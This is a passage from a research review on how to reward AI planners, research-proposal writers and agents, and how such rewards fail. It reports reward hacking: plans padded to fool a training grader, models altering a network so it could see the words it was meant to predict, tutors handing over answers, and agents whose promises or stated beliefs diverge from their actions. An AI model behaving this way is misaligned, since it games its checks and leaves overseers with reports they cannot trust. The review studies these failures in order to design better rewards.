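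Executors often depart from the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found that a common type of executor kept the plan's structure in only 22% to 45% of attempts, depending on the benchmark. Executors built to enforce the structure raised the success rate from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks.

If developers reward a planner when the executor succeeds, training may reinforce a bad plan because a strong executor succeeded despite it, or discourage a good plan because a weak executor failed with it. Developers can instead base the reward on a rating of the plan, on how much the plan improves the executor's results, or on both.

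### Paying for a rating

Peng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, trained one model in four roles. A challenger writes math and programming problems, a planner writes a plan for each, a solver answers, and a critic rates the problems and plans. The planner's reward leaves out whether the answer was right:

planner reward = 0.5 × critic's rating + 0.5 × format

The solver gets 60% of its reward for a correct answer, 20% for format and 20% for the plan's rating. If the critic rates a plan below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the solver works without the plan and loses the 20% for its rating.

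The critic's reward depends only on format, so nothing in this training ties its ratings to results. A plan that the critic rates highly earns the full reward whether or not it helps the solver. The four roles also share weights, so training the planner changes the critic too.

The method raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average over nine benchmarks from 40.4% to 42.0%, and a 7-billion-parameter model's from 47.6% to 50.1%. Peng and colleagues then tested the smaller model with one role left untrained at a time. Its average fell to 39.5% with the challenger untrained, 38.2% with the solver untrained and 40.4% with the critic untrained. They did not run this test for the planner or try a different planner reward, so the contribution of the planner's reward is unknown.

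Accuracy on validation problems peaked at 69.5% after 100 to 140 training steps and fell to 61.6% by step 240. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model became too specialized in problems it had written itself. Accuracy could also have fallen because the planner was learning to get high ratings from the critic without helping the solver more. Comparing the critic's ratings with the solver's success over those steps would help distinguish the two explanations.

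In *WebAnchor*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward the plan and the result in separate stages. Their agent answers questions by searching the web, using the same model to plan and execute. They first checked how much the first step matters by continuing eight times from correct and from incorrect first steps. Average accuracy was 24 to 31 points lower after an incorrect first step, depending on the benchmark.

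In the first stage of training, a language model grades the opening plan from 0 to 5 on each of six qualities, such as whether it covers every condition in the question. This stage changes only how the model being trained writes its plan. In the second stage, the whole attempt earns 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Yu and colleagues developed the grading rubric from successful and failed attempts and required it to separate correct from incorrect plans with an AUC of at least 0.8, so the rating had some connection to results before training began.

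The table shows results for a 30-billion-parameter model on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches.

| Training | Rated coverage of the question | Rated efficiency of the plan | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 36.0 | 53.8 | 44.0% | 65.0% |
| Plan rating only | 48.2 | 65.4 | 42.0% | 57.0% |
| Plan rating, then success | 50.2 | 63.4 | 46.0% | 67.5% |

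Training on the plan rating alone produced better-rated plans but fewer correct answers than training on success. The model trained only on plans may have exploited the rating, but it also had no training in carrying out plans, which could explain the difference. Comparing it with the model before either kind of training would show whether the better-rated plans had made its answers worse.

The two-stage method did best. Accuracy on one attempt was 43.3% when Yu and colleagues replaced the first-stage rating with a reward for success, and 44.2% when they used a simpler plan rating. The margins are uncertain because the baseline results in the paper's text and tables differ by two points, which is as large as the method's advantage over training on success.

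### Success and gain in an invented example

Suppose a developer tests one plan with two executors, many times each. These numbers are invented.

| Executor | Success without the plan | Success with the plan | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| Weak | 20% | 50% | 30 points |

Judged by raw success, the plan looks good with the strong executor and mediocre with the weak one. Comparing success with and without the plan shows that the strong executor would usually have succeeded anyway, while the plan more than doubled the weak executor's success rate.

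Subtracting the success rate without a plan shows whether the plan helped, but it may not change what the planner learns. Suppose the strong executor succeeds 70% of the time without a plan, and 70%, 75%, 80% and 85% of the time with four different plans for the same task. The gains are 0, 5, 10 and 15 points. GRPO compares the plans only with one another, so their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 whether the reward is success or gain. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Correct Is Not Enough* that any part of the reward that is the same for every plan in a group cancels out.

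The baseline matters if training compares plans for different tasks, because plans for easy tasks would otherwise look better than they are. It also matters if the reward uses the gain in any way other than adding it up.

### Paying for gain with a strong and a weak executor

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, run two executors with and without each plan. Both are versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but one has had extra training on the tasks. On ALFWorld, the trained version succeeds 85% to 89% of the time without a plan, and the original 23% to 28%. Each executor contributes

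executor capability gain = 1.2^(steps saved) if it does better with the plan, otherwise 0

The planner's reward is the sum of the two, plus a point for format. It depends on whether the executor improved but not on how much, and a plan that causes a failure scores no worse than one that changes nothing.

Because each comparison uses only one run with the plan and one without, a useless plan can also earn this reward by luck. In the invented example, ignoring the bonus for saved steps, a plan earns the reward when the executor succeeds with it and fails without it. If the runs are independent, the probability of this with the strong executor is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for the helpful plan and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for a plan that makes no difference. With the weak executor, the probabilities are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so its runs separate the two plans much better.

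The experiments fit this pattern. Si and colleagues trained planners with different rewards and gave their plans to GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. The table shows GPT-4.1's average success on ALFWorld.

| Planner | Success of GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|
| None | 75.5% |
| Trained only to imitate example plans | 79.6% |
| Also rewarded for the strong executor's gain | 80.0% |
| Also rewarded for the weak executor's raw success | 81.5% |
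| Also rewarded for the weak executor's gain | 82.7% |
| Also rewarded for both executors' gains | 84.0% |

Rewarding the planner for the strong executor's gain barely improved on imitation alone. Rewarding it for the weak executor's gain worked 1.2 points better than rewarding it for that executor's raw success. The comparison with a run without the plan may not explain this difference, because only the gain reward included a bonus for saved steps. When Si and colleagues removed that bonus from the reward that used both executors, average success fell from 84.0% to 83.2%.

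The bonus for saving steps can outweigh everything else in the reward. In one example, GPT-4.1 had to put a hot cup in a cabinet. Without a plan, it heated a mug instead and repeatedly output that the task was finished until it reached the 30-step limit. With a plan from the trained planner, it succeeded in 16 steps. For saving 14 steps, the formula would multiply the plan's reward by 1.2^14, or about 12.8. A larger bonus, which doubled the reward for each step saved, lowered average success to about 82.9%.

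### Paying for a rating only if the plan helps

Han and colleagues combine all three signals in a method called TraceLift. The planner writes its reasoning about a problem, and a fixed executor uses it to write the program or answer. The reward is

reward = 0.5 × result + 0.5 × rating × uplift

The result is 1 if the executor's output is correct and 0 otherwise. The uplift is the executor's success rate over three runs with the reasoning minus its success rate over three runs without the reasoning. The rating, from 0 to 1, comes from a model that sees only the problem and the reasoning. Han and colleagues trained this model on 6,000 problems, each with one sound piece of reasoning and several copies of that reasoning with deliberate errors added.

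Multiplying the rating by the uplift keeps a good rating from making up for a lack of results. With the weak executor in the invented example, the plan earns 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.385 on average if its rating is 0.9, and 0.295 if it is 0.3. A plan that leaves success at 20% earns 0.1 whatever its rating. If a plan lowers success to 10%, a higher rating reduces the reward, from 0.035 at a rating of 0.3 to 0.005 at a rating of 0.9.

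An example from TraceLift shows why a rating alone can mislead. One plan for computing Fibonacci numbers gave the usual recursive definition, which is mathematically correct and would look sensible to a judge, but an executor that follows it may write a program too slow to pass the tests. The TraceLift planner instead produced a plan to keep the last two numbers and update them in a loop.

Han and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter planner with several versions of the reward to find out which parts of the reward mattered. The table shows the share of programs that passed their tests across four sets of coding problems.

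| Reward | Programs that passed |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 50.49% |
| Result only | 52.28% |
| Result and rating, without uplift | 51.55% |
| Rating × uplift, without the result | 52.69% |
| Full reward, with a general-purpose model's rating | 51.55% |
| Full reward, with the trained model's rating | 54.89% |

Removing the uplift term lowered performance by 3.34 points and left the planner slightly worse than one rewarded only for results. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that a plan's rating needs a connection to the executor. On HumanEval, one of the four sets, the score of the planner trained without the uplift term fell from 68.90% before training to 65.85% after. Exploitation could explain this drop, but the drop is not enough to establish that exploitation occurred.

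The smaller differences in the table may be chance. The general-purpose model gave a perfect rating to 95.5% of the plans in a sample of 600. According to Han and colleagues' analysis, a nearly constant rating leaves the plans ranked by success alone, so the planner trained on these ratings should have matched the one rewarded only for results. It scored 0.73 points lower, as did the planner without the uplift term. The score was 53.75% when uplift was measured with one run, 54.89% with three runs and 53.18% with five, even though more runs measure uplift more accurately. Han and colleagues suggest that averaging over five runs blurred useful differences between plans.

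The full reward's advantage over rewarding results alone is better established. It appeared in all three model families tested, ranging from 2.0 to 2.6 points on code and 0.8 to 4.5 points on math, averaged over three runs. The planners did not achieve it by writing more, since near the end of training the 7-billion-parameter planner given the full reward averaged 136 tokens of reasoning, compared with 166 for the one rewarded only for results.

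### Plans that contain the answer

A planner can earn a high gain by solving the problem itself and writing the answer into the plan. In one successful plan that Han and colleagues describe, the planner adds up a runner's weekly hours and then computes the runner's speed as 60/6 = 10, so the executor only has to copy the answer. This may not matter to a developer who only wants correct answers, but the measured gain then reflects the planner's ability to solve problems and gives little evidence of whether it can guide another model.

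TraceLift only partly protects against planners that give away the solution. Its rating model is trained on examples that penalize reasoning for revealing the finished program, but the math rubric has no equivalent penalty. Han and colleagues did not test how often their trained planners gave away the solution.

The closest test comes from tutoring, where giving away the answer defeats the purpose. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, trained a tutor to help a fixed 8-billion-parameter model that played the student. After each conversation, the student attempted a new version of the problem and could see only its own messages. When the student improved, the tutor's reward was based on

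learning gain = (success after − success before) / (1 − success before)

They added two gates, which replaced this reward with a penalty if the tutor said something false or handed over the solution. A 4-billion-parameter tutor handed over the solution in 31% of conversations with the gates, compared with 61% without them. The average gain was almost the same, at 0.25 with the gates and 0.23 without.

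Even this carefully designed test of the student's progress therefore gave the tutor little incentive to stop giving answers away. Macina and colleagues trained each version only once, so the exact percentages could vary, but the versions differed much more in behavior than in gain.

This shortcut is harder to use in household tasks, because the planner writes the plan before anyone has looked around the room to see where objects are. It could still have memorized rooms from its training. But GPT-4.1 succeeded almost as often with Si and colleagues' plans in new rooms (83.6%) as in familiar ones (84.3%), so memorized locations probably explain little of the benefit.

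### Plans that suit one executor

A plan can also work because it suits one executor's habits, such as a tendency to forget a certain check. Si and colleagues tested this most thoroughly. Their planner learned from two small Llama models, but its plans raised ALFWorld success from 76.3% to 88.1% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, from 73.4% to 83.9% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from about 86% to 90.5% for GPT-5. Training with strong and weak executors from different model families did not help, as GPT-4.1's success was then 82.5% instead of 84.0%.

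Han and colleagues evaluated each planner with an executor from its own family, so their main results don't show whether the reasoning would help other models. Their planners also got better at solving math problems alone. Macina and colleagues warn that training a tutor with one fixed student risks fitting it to that student's mistakes. Their largest tutor still did well with a different simulated student, but they did not test it with people.

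### The cost of extra runs

Rewarding raw success takes one run per plan. Si and colleagues generate eight plans for each task and run each plan with two executors, so each task takes 16 runs with a plan and at least one run per executor without one. TraceLift needs up to four runs with each plan, one for the result and three for the uplift, and three without it. Han and colleagues tested how the number of runs affected accuracy, but not whether using the same computing time for more training with a simpler reward would have worked better.

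Si and colleagues report that their method cuts training costs by a factor of eight, because the planner needs about 50 rounds of reinforcement learning and an executor needs about 400. But their reward uses a strong executor that has already been trained for those 400 rounds. The saving therefore applies to a developer who already has such an executor or who uses the planner with many other executors. Si and colleagues left commercial models out of the reward because of the cost and time.

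The measurement is even harder in systems with many executors. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 trains an orchestrator that divides work among up to 100 agents, and measuring the gain from each assignment would require a separate run without that assignment. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes how Kimi K2.5's reward instead adds terms for working in parallel and for finishing to the score for overall performance. A separate measure of the critical steps discourages the orchestrator from creating parallel work that brings no progress.

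Running a plan repeatedly is practical when a small model executes it in a simulation, but rarely when people or an automated laboratory have to carry out a research plan.

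## Do highly rated research proposals hold up when carried out?

Carrying out a research proposal can take months, so reviewers usually have to judge it from its text. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested such judgments in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* by having researchers carry out proposals that experts had already rated.

### Forty-three proposals put into practice

The proposals came from an earlier experiment, reported in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024). In it, 49 researchers in natural language processing each wrote one proposal, and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote others on the same topics. All the proposals concerned new ways of prompting language models, for example to reduce bias or improve coding. Another model rewrote them in a uniform style, and 79 experts rated them from 1 to 10 without knowing their source. They rated the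 AI proposals as more novel on average (5.64 against 4.84).

For the follow-up, Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each a proposal on a topic the researcher had chosen. Twenty-four received an AI proposal and 19 received a human one. They had three months and could change details of the experiments, but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average, and each submitted code and a short paper. Fifty-eight expert reviewers, who also did not know whether the ideas came from AI or humans, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

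| Average score | AI, before | AI, after | Human, before | Human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The effectiveness score was a prediction before execution, and afterwards reflected how well the method had worked compared with established ones. It fell by 1.88 points for the AI ideas and 0.05 for the human ideas. Scores on all four measures fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones.

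The AI ideas' final scores were lower than the human ideas' on every measure, but none of the differences is statistically significant when each idea counts as one data point (p = 0.27 for effectiveness). Most become significant when each review counts separately, but each project had four or five reviews, and several reviews of one project provide little evidence about AI ideas in general. It is therefore safer to conclude that the AI ideas lost their lead than that they turned out worse.

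The early ratings also poorly predicted which ideas within each group would succeed. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. For excitement, the correlation was −0.32 among AI ideas, so proposals rated more exciting tended to become papers rated less exciting. With only 24 AI ideas, these correlations are imprecise, and a moderately useful rating could have produced a correlation of 0.17 by chance.

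### Why the scores fell

One possible explanation is that the researchers weakened the AI ideas while carrying them out. They made about three changes per project in both groups, mostly to datasets, models and prompts. Six AI proposals included evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages, which the researchers replaced with cheaper automatic ones. One reviewer had praised such an evaluation as a potential major contribution, and a later reviewer criticized its absence. But leaving out these six projects hardly changed the results.

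Si and colleagues found a better explanation in the written reviews. Before execution, reviewers often assumed that the method would work and rated how interesting it would be if it did. After execution, reviewers could see that one method for more empathetic answers barely improved on a simple prompt, and that another required a great deal of computation. They also noticed missing comparisons and unsuitable measurements that earlier reviewers had rarely mentioned.

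Reviewers examined the finished human projects just as closely, and those projects kept their scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness, so stricter reviewing alone can't explain why the AI ideas' scores fell so much further. The AI proposals may have benefited more from the assumption that the method would work. They were also about 30% longer than the human ones, but nobody tested whether length affected the ratings.

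### The selection that came before the ratings

The AI proposals had already been screened. For each topic, Claude wrote 4,000 ideas, of which only about 200 were distinct, and then compared these in pairs over five rounds. The ideas that won most often formed one set of 49. Chenglei Si, the first author, chose a second set of 49 by hand from the same pool, and 17 ideas were in both sets.

Such a contest can produce the optimizer's curse, in which the winner of a noisy comparison tends to be worse than it was judged to be. The contest would have favored ideas that looked better to the expert reviewers than they were if Claude overrated the same features as the reviewers, but its preferences had little in common with theirs. When Si and colleagues tested Claude on the ideas that reviewers had rated highest and lowest, it put 53.3% in the correct group, where guessing would give 50%. The reviewers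 did not agree much among themselves either, reaching 56.1% on a similar test.

Chance may have contributed more to the difference between the two groups' changes. The 24 AI ideas that researchers carried out had an average expected effectiveness of 6.00, while the two full sets of AI ideas averaged 5.48 and 5.57. The 19 human ideas carried out averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all 49. If these gaps came entirely from noise in the ratings, a second rating would, on average, lower the AI score by 0.4 to 0.5 points and raise the human score by about 0.3. That would explain 0.7 to 0.8 points of the 1.83-point difference between the groups' changes, which is less than half.

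Nobody had trained the AI system to please the reviewers, so the study measured the gap between the proposals' ratings and their results, but not how a model might learn to exploit it. The study also left out AI ideas that hadn't been selected. Carrying out some of those would show whether selection had widened the gap.

### Can current models predict the results?

Newer models can predict to some extent how experiments will turn out. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six frontier models seven recent papers and had them propose small follow-up experiments. Each model estimated the probability that each of its experiments would pass a threshold the model had set, and ranked its proposals. Other AI agents then attempted all 415 proposed experiments and completed 412.

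The forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.192. This score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Always forecasting the success rate of experiments on the other papers would have scored 0.240. A fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the experiment descriptions, forecast about as well as the model that had designed the experiments.

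The models were less successful at choosing among their own proposals. Three language models judged the finished experiments, and their favorite matched the proposer's top choice in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random choice. But the experiment the proposer had written down first matched the judges' favorite about as often. Since the judges were also models, these figures don't show how human researchers would value the experiments.

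A judge may also prefer an untested version of an idea. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) took 26 ideas that researchers had carried out and compared each with an untested rewrite. A judge who read only the final text preferred the rewrite in ten of the pairs, and access to related literature did not prevent this. Nobody carried out the rewrites, so some of them may have been better.

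### Training against a hidden checklist

Goel and colleagues trained a model to write research plans that would be rated highly, but nobody carried out the plans. The grader was a frozen copy of the original 30-billion-parameter model. They gave the grader ten criteria and a reference solution for each research goal, and withheld both from the planner. This extra information makes grading easier than planning, so a model can usefully grade plans that it could not have written.

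A criterion counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan also satisfied all seven general guidelines, one of which excludes vague proposals. The reward was

reward = criteria met / 10 − penalty

where the penalty was 1 if the final plan exceeded 750 words or lacked the required markers, and 0 otherwise. A plan that met seven criteria scored 0.7, or −0.3 if it was too long.

Twenty-five machine learning experts compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 research goals. Three experts judged each pair of plans, and Goel and colleagues allowed each expert 45 minutes per pair, or 225 hours in total.

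| Question | Experts who preferred the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Which plan is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better meets the stated requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which investigates the question more soundly? | 72.5% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

The overall score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The experts had not written the criteria or served as graders in training, so their preference is good evidence that the plans improved in ways that researchers recognize. It is weaker evidence about results, because the 73.4% is a prediction from the text, and similar predictions in the execution study had almost no correlation with actual effectiveness. Comparing two plans for the same goal may be easier than rating a single proposal, but nobody carried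 out the plans to check the predictions.

### When the grader and a stronger judge disagreed

During training, Goel and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model than the training grader, grade the plans. Both graders' scores rose at first, but after about 120 steps only the training grader's kept rising. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which the researchers suspect was fooling the training grader. They therefore used the model from step 100 for their main results.

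The two graders disagreed most clearly about cost. The training grader rated the plans as increasingly efficient in their use of money and effort, while Claude rated them as increasingly inefficient. The human experts also found the trained model's plans less feasible and needlessly complex, even though training had stopped early. Claude and the experts thus both saw a decline in a quality for which the model was earning more reward. This is good evidence that training exploited an error in the grader, although it relies on other opinions of the plans, not on what they would have cost to carry out.

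Stopping early worked because a stronger judge was available. Developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to consult, and Goel and colleagues say these developers would need human experts instead. The experts would have to judge plans repeatedly during training, and they could correct only the errors visible in the text.

### When the question contains the answer

A checklist can also reward a plan for restating the task. In the example of improving software documentation, the research goal asks for a method that is fully automated and can handle many tools, and two of the ten criteria repeat these requirements. A plan could address both by restating the request.

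Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, call this criterion leakage. They gave a language model each question with its criteria and asked which criteria could be inferred from the question alone. The share of criteria that could be inferred ranged from 11.90% to 34.10% across earlier datasets. It was 31.29% for the machine learning goals of Goel and colleagues and highest, at 34.10%, for their goals from recent preprints.

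About three in ten criteria (31%) could be met by paraphrasing the question, but a plan that does this would not necessarily earn 0.3, because a vague promise should fail the general guidelines in Goel and colleagues' method. To test how much these guidelines matter, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model with and without them. Claude judged that the resulting plans met 29.7% of the criteria with the guidelines and 19.8% without them. One would expect this gap if the reward without guidelines gave credit for merely mentioning each item, although the researchers did not count how often plans did so.

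Some overlap between the question and the criteria is also desirable. The experts considered 84% of the criteria at least necessary for a good plan. Removing every criterion that repeats the request would leave the grader unable to check whether the plan follows it. If a researcher asks for an automated method, a plan that needs manual work should lose points. A criterion that only repeats this request would be better if it required the plan to explain how it achieves automation.

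PaperGym reduces leakage by taking the question from a paper's goal and background, and the reference answer from its method and experimental design. A model then proposes criteria, some from the question alone and others from both the question and the answer, and the procedure keeps the ten most important. Only 3.73% of the criteria in the resulting 20,000 tasks could be inferred from the question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash both wrote the criteria and measured the leakage, so an independent check would be useful.

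Wang and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on PaperGym tasks and another on RubricHub Science, a dataset with 17.39% leakage. A language model judge compared plans from both copies and the untrained model, choosing the PaperGym model's plan as the best 58.1% of the time and the RubricHub model's 28.2%. The datasets differ in much more than leakage, so the cause of this advantage is unclear. The experiment also did not measure whether either model had learned to paraphrase. To find out, researchers could train two models on the same questions, one using a checklist with leaked criteria and the other using a checklist without them, and count the criteria that each model's plans merely restate.

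### Rewarding the experiment instead of the proposal

In *PaperGym*, as in the work of Goel and colleagues, the reward depended only on the text of a plan. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, rewarded ideas for their experimental results instead. They chose two problems in which an automated system could write the code for an idea, run it and measure the outcome:

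- Train a language model with 124 million parameters for 25 minutes so that it predicts text as well as possible. The reward was 1 divided by the validation loss, a measure of prediction error.
- Improve a method for training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve math problems. The reward was the trained model's accuracy on validation problems.

An idea earned 0 if its experiment failed to run. A 30-billion-parameter model proposed the ideas and learned from these rewards through GRPO. For the math problem, each training step compared 256 ideas, each tested on its own graphics processor. The text prediction problem needed eight processors for each of 128 ideas, or 1,024 processors at a time.

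The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 on the math problem and from 0.194 to 0.246 on text prediction. But the reward for the best idea in each batch did not rise steadily on either problem. Even after rising, the math average was below the unmodified method's 0.480, partly because failed experiments counted as 0.

On text prediction, the model increasingly proposed the same two simple changes. One replaced a standard component of the network with a similar one, and the other averaged several saved versions of the network. These two changes accounted for 51 of 128 ideas at the start and 119 by the end.

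Training can favor simple ideas because their code fails less often. Suppose a simple change always runs and gives an accuracy of 0.45, while an ambitious idea reaches 0.60 when it works, but its code fails 60% of the time. Counting failures as zero, the ambitious idea averages 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.24, so training favors the simple change. But a researcher who can test many ideas and keep the best would prefer the ambitious one.

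The model's reasoning before each idea also became shorter. Early in training, the ideas that followed the longest reasoning were less likely to run successfully, probably because they were more complex. Si and colleagues briefly tried rewarding length, penalizing similar ideas and showing the model its earlier attempts, but none clearly helped.

Average performance was the wrong target for researchers who wanted one outstanding idea. The measurements may have been accurate, and the model had not found a way to make bad ideas look good. Developers who reward results no longer have to rely on a proposal to predict its outcome, but they still have to choose which outcomes matter.

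The reward also depended on which system wrote the code. In a separate test on the math problem, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas produced a valid result when Claude implemented them, but only 42% of them did when GPT-5 implemented them. An idea can therefore earn 0 because of the model that implements it, a problem shared by planners that rely on another model.

Measuring results did not rule out cheating either. Several times while Si and colleagues were developing the text prediction problem, models changed the network in ways that gave it access to the words it was supposed to predict. To prevent this, the researchers kept the evaluation settings fixed and had the network predict one token at a time during the final test.

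### Searching for the best idea

Si and colleagues also ran an evolutionary search, which used the experimental results without training the model that proposed the ideas. The model saw earlier ideas with their results, combined successful ones and proposed new ones. Within ten rounds, the search found a method that reached 69.4% on the math problem, compared with 48.0% for the original method and 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same task. On text prediction, it cut the time needed to reach a fixed level of performance from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, though the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

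The search used stronger models than the reinforcement learning experiment, so the comparison does not show that search is better. The 69.4% may also be slightly too high, because the researchers selected the best of hundreds of ideas by their accuracy on the same validation problems. Still, the same kind of feedback can produce better discoveries when the procedure keeps the best idea instead of trying to raise the average score.

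Even a reward for successful experiments can encourage caution if the model chooses what counts as success. In the study by Kanke, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol set stricter tests than Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 25% of their sound experiments passed, compared with 52% for the Claude models. But the GPT models proposed far more experiments that went beyond the original paper in non-obvious ways. A reward for passing would have favored the safer proposals, even though half of the sound experiments that failed their own test still produced informative evidence.

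### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies shows whether training on ratings of proposals makes research results worse. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* measured results but involved no training. Goel and colleagues and *PaperGym* trained models on ratings, but nobody carried out the plans. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* combined training with execution, but its reward came from the results. The studies do show that expert ratings can favor AI proposals that lose their advantage once carried out, and that a model can learn to get points from its grader that a stronger judge would not give.

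To connect these findings, researchers could save copies of a planner throughout its training on a checklist, have each copy write plans for the same goals, and carry out the plans. If the ratings kept rising while the results got worse, this would be direct evidence that the planner was exploiting the checklist. Cost is no longer a serious obstacle for small machine learning experiments. In Kanke's study, each model's five experiments cost about $15 on average, including the proposals and repeat runs to check the results. Plans that take months of human work, such as medical ones, would still be much harder to test.

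## Can a model be rewarded for what it says it will do or has done?

Besides writing research proposals that others may carry out, agents make statements about their own conduct. An agent may promise to follow a rule before it acts, state what it believes while it acts, and claim afterwards that the task is done. These statements take little work to score because the judge needs only the text, but a model can often improve them without improving what it does.

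### Promises

Kang and colleagues compared three models' stated intentions with their behavior under pressure, using scenarios from 12 regulated fields. Another model rated the strength of each stated commitment from 1 to 5, and every tested model scored at least 4 in every run. The tested model then received a scenario and chose what to do, and a follow-up message challenged its choice.

| Model | Average commitment score | Runs that complied under pressure |
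|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.98 | 97.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4.94 | 94.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.90 | 93.8% |

The models kept most of their promises, but the promises could not be used to predict which runs would end in a violation. In these runs, the models received a description of a rule-abiding assistant and examples of it resisting pressure. Without this material, Gemma's compliance fell to 91.2% of runs, but it still made a strong commitment in every run.

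If a developer gave a reward of 1 for any commitment rated 4 or higher, every answer would earn 1. GRPO would then have no differences in reward to learn from, as when every program in a group fails its tests. This would be true however differently the model behaved afterwards.

The raw ratings vary a little, with some answers scoring 4 and others 5. If four answers scored 5, 5, 5 and 4, their advantages would be about 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73, and training would favor the most absolute wording. The three models' average ratings fall in the same order as their compliance, but three models are too few to show that ratings and compliance are linked. Training would also need that link to hold across different answers from the same model.

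Kang and colleagues suggest that a question about the specific scenario might produce more informative answers, though they did not test one. A developer could also reward a model for keeping its promises, but this requires observing what the model does, in which case the developer could reward compliance directly.

### Beliefs stated while acting

A statement such as "the door is locked" is more specific than a promise, and a developer who knows the state of the environment can check it. But a model can state a correct belief and still act as if it were false.

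Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied this in a simple grid world. The model, gpt-oss-20b, saw the whole map as text and had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers estimated its beliefs about the current state from its internal activations, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each state. They then calculated

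belief–action gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the chosen action

where both expectations use the model's estimated beliefs. Over 3,194 decisions, the gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The estimated beliefs became less precise during reasoning, so a clearer picture of the state does not explain the improvement. The sizes of these gaps are uncertain, however. The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of the model's actions before reasoning and 45.2% after, and guessing among the four possible actions would achieve 25%.

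Okcu and colleagues found more direct evidence in the model's own statements. They interrupted its reasoning to ask which action it preferred and what it believed about the state. The preferred action changed 682 times, but in only 14 of these cases did at least one of six answers about the state change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In 66 of the 161 changes from an optimal action to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct, so a reward for accurate statements would have been at its maximum both before and after the change. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and moved that way anyway.

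Okcu and colleagues did not train the model, but in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained agents with rewards for stated beliefs. The agents look for a hidden answer, such as which of four cups covers a red cylinder, and decide when they have enough evidence to answer. Before each action, the agent lists the answers it still considers possible. Untrained models often ignored their lists. On turns where the evidence was insufficient and the list named several answers, they still answered 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and the tasks.

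In one baseline, a language model judge that knew the hidden answer rewarded the true claims in each stated belief. The agent's actions earned a reward only at the end, if its answer was correct. In an example from Sin and colleagues, the agent has ruled out cups 1 and 3. If it names cups 2 and 4 in its stated belief, it scores 1/2. If it names only cup 4, it scores 1 or 0, depending on where the cylinder is. That also averages 1/2, so the agent gains nothing by admitting that it is unsure.

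Sin and colleagues propose rewarding the agent's action instead. A simulator calculates which answers are still consistent with the evidence and penalizes the agent for answering too early, even if the guess is right. When cups 2 and 4 are both still possible, lifting either one scores 0 and naming either one as the answer scores −7.42. The agent still states its beliefs, but the reward does not depend on them.

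The table shows results for three models on three sets of tasks. Accuracy is the average of the nine combinations, and the ranges cover the three models.

| Training | Accuracy | Answers given before the evidence was sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 76–87% |
| None, but the agent states its beliefs | 29.4% | 66–87% |
| Judge rewards beliefs, final answer also rewarded | 33.5% | 56–83% |
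| Actions rewarded according to the evidence | 42.7% | 44–46% |

The agents trained with the judge became more accurate, but they still gave most of their answers too early. The last two methods also use different training algorithms, so the reward may not explain the whole difference between them.

A second experiment separates the rewards more clearly. Sin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model and scored its stated beliefs against the exact evidence, without a judge. The model worked on puzzles like the cups, examined large pictures only through a small window, and searched simulated kitchens.

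| Reward | Puzzles | Pictures | Kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the agent states its beliefs) | 24.5% | 18.2% | 34.0% |
| Beliefs only | 24.6% | 14.6% | 19.7% |
| Actions only | 35.3% | 23.9% | 55.5% |
| Both | 35.9% | 21.7% | 45.8% |

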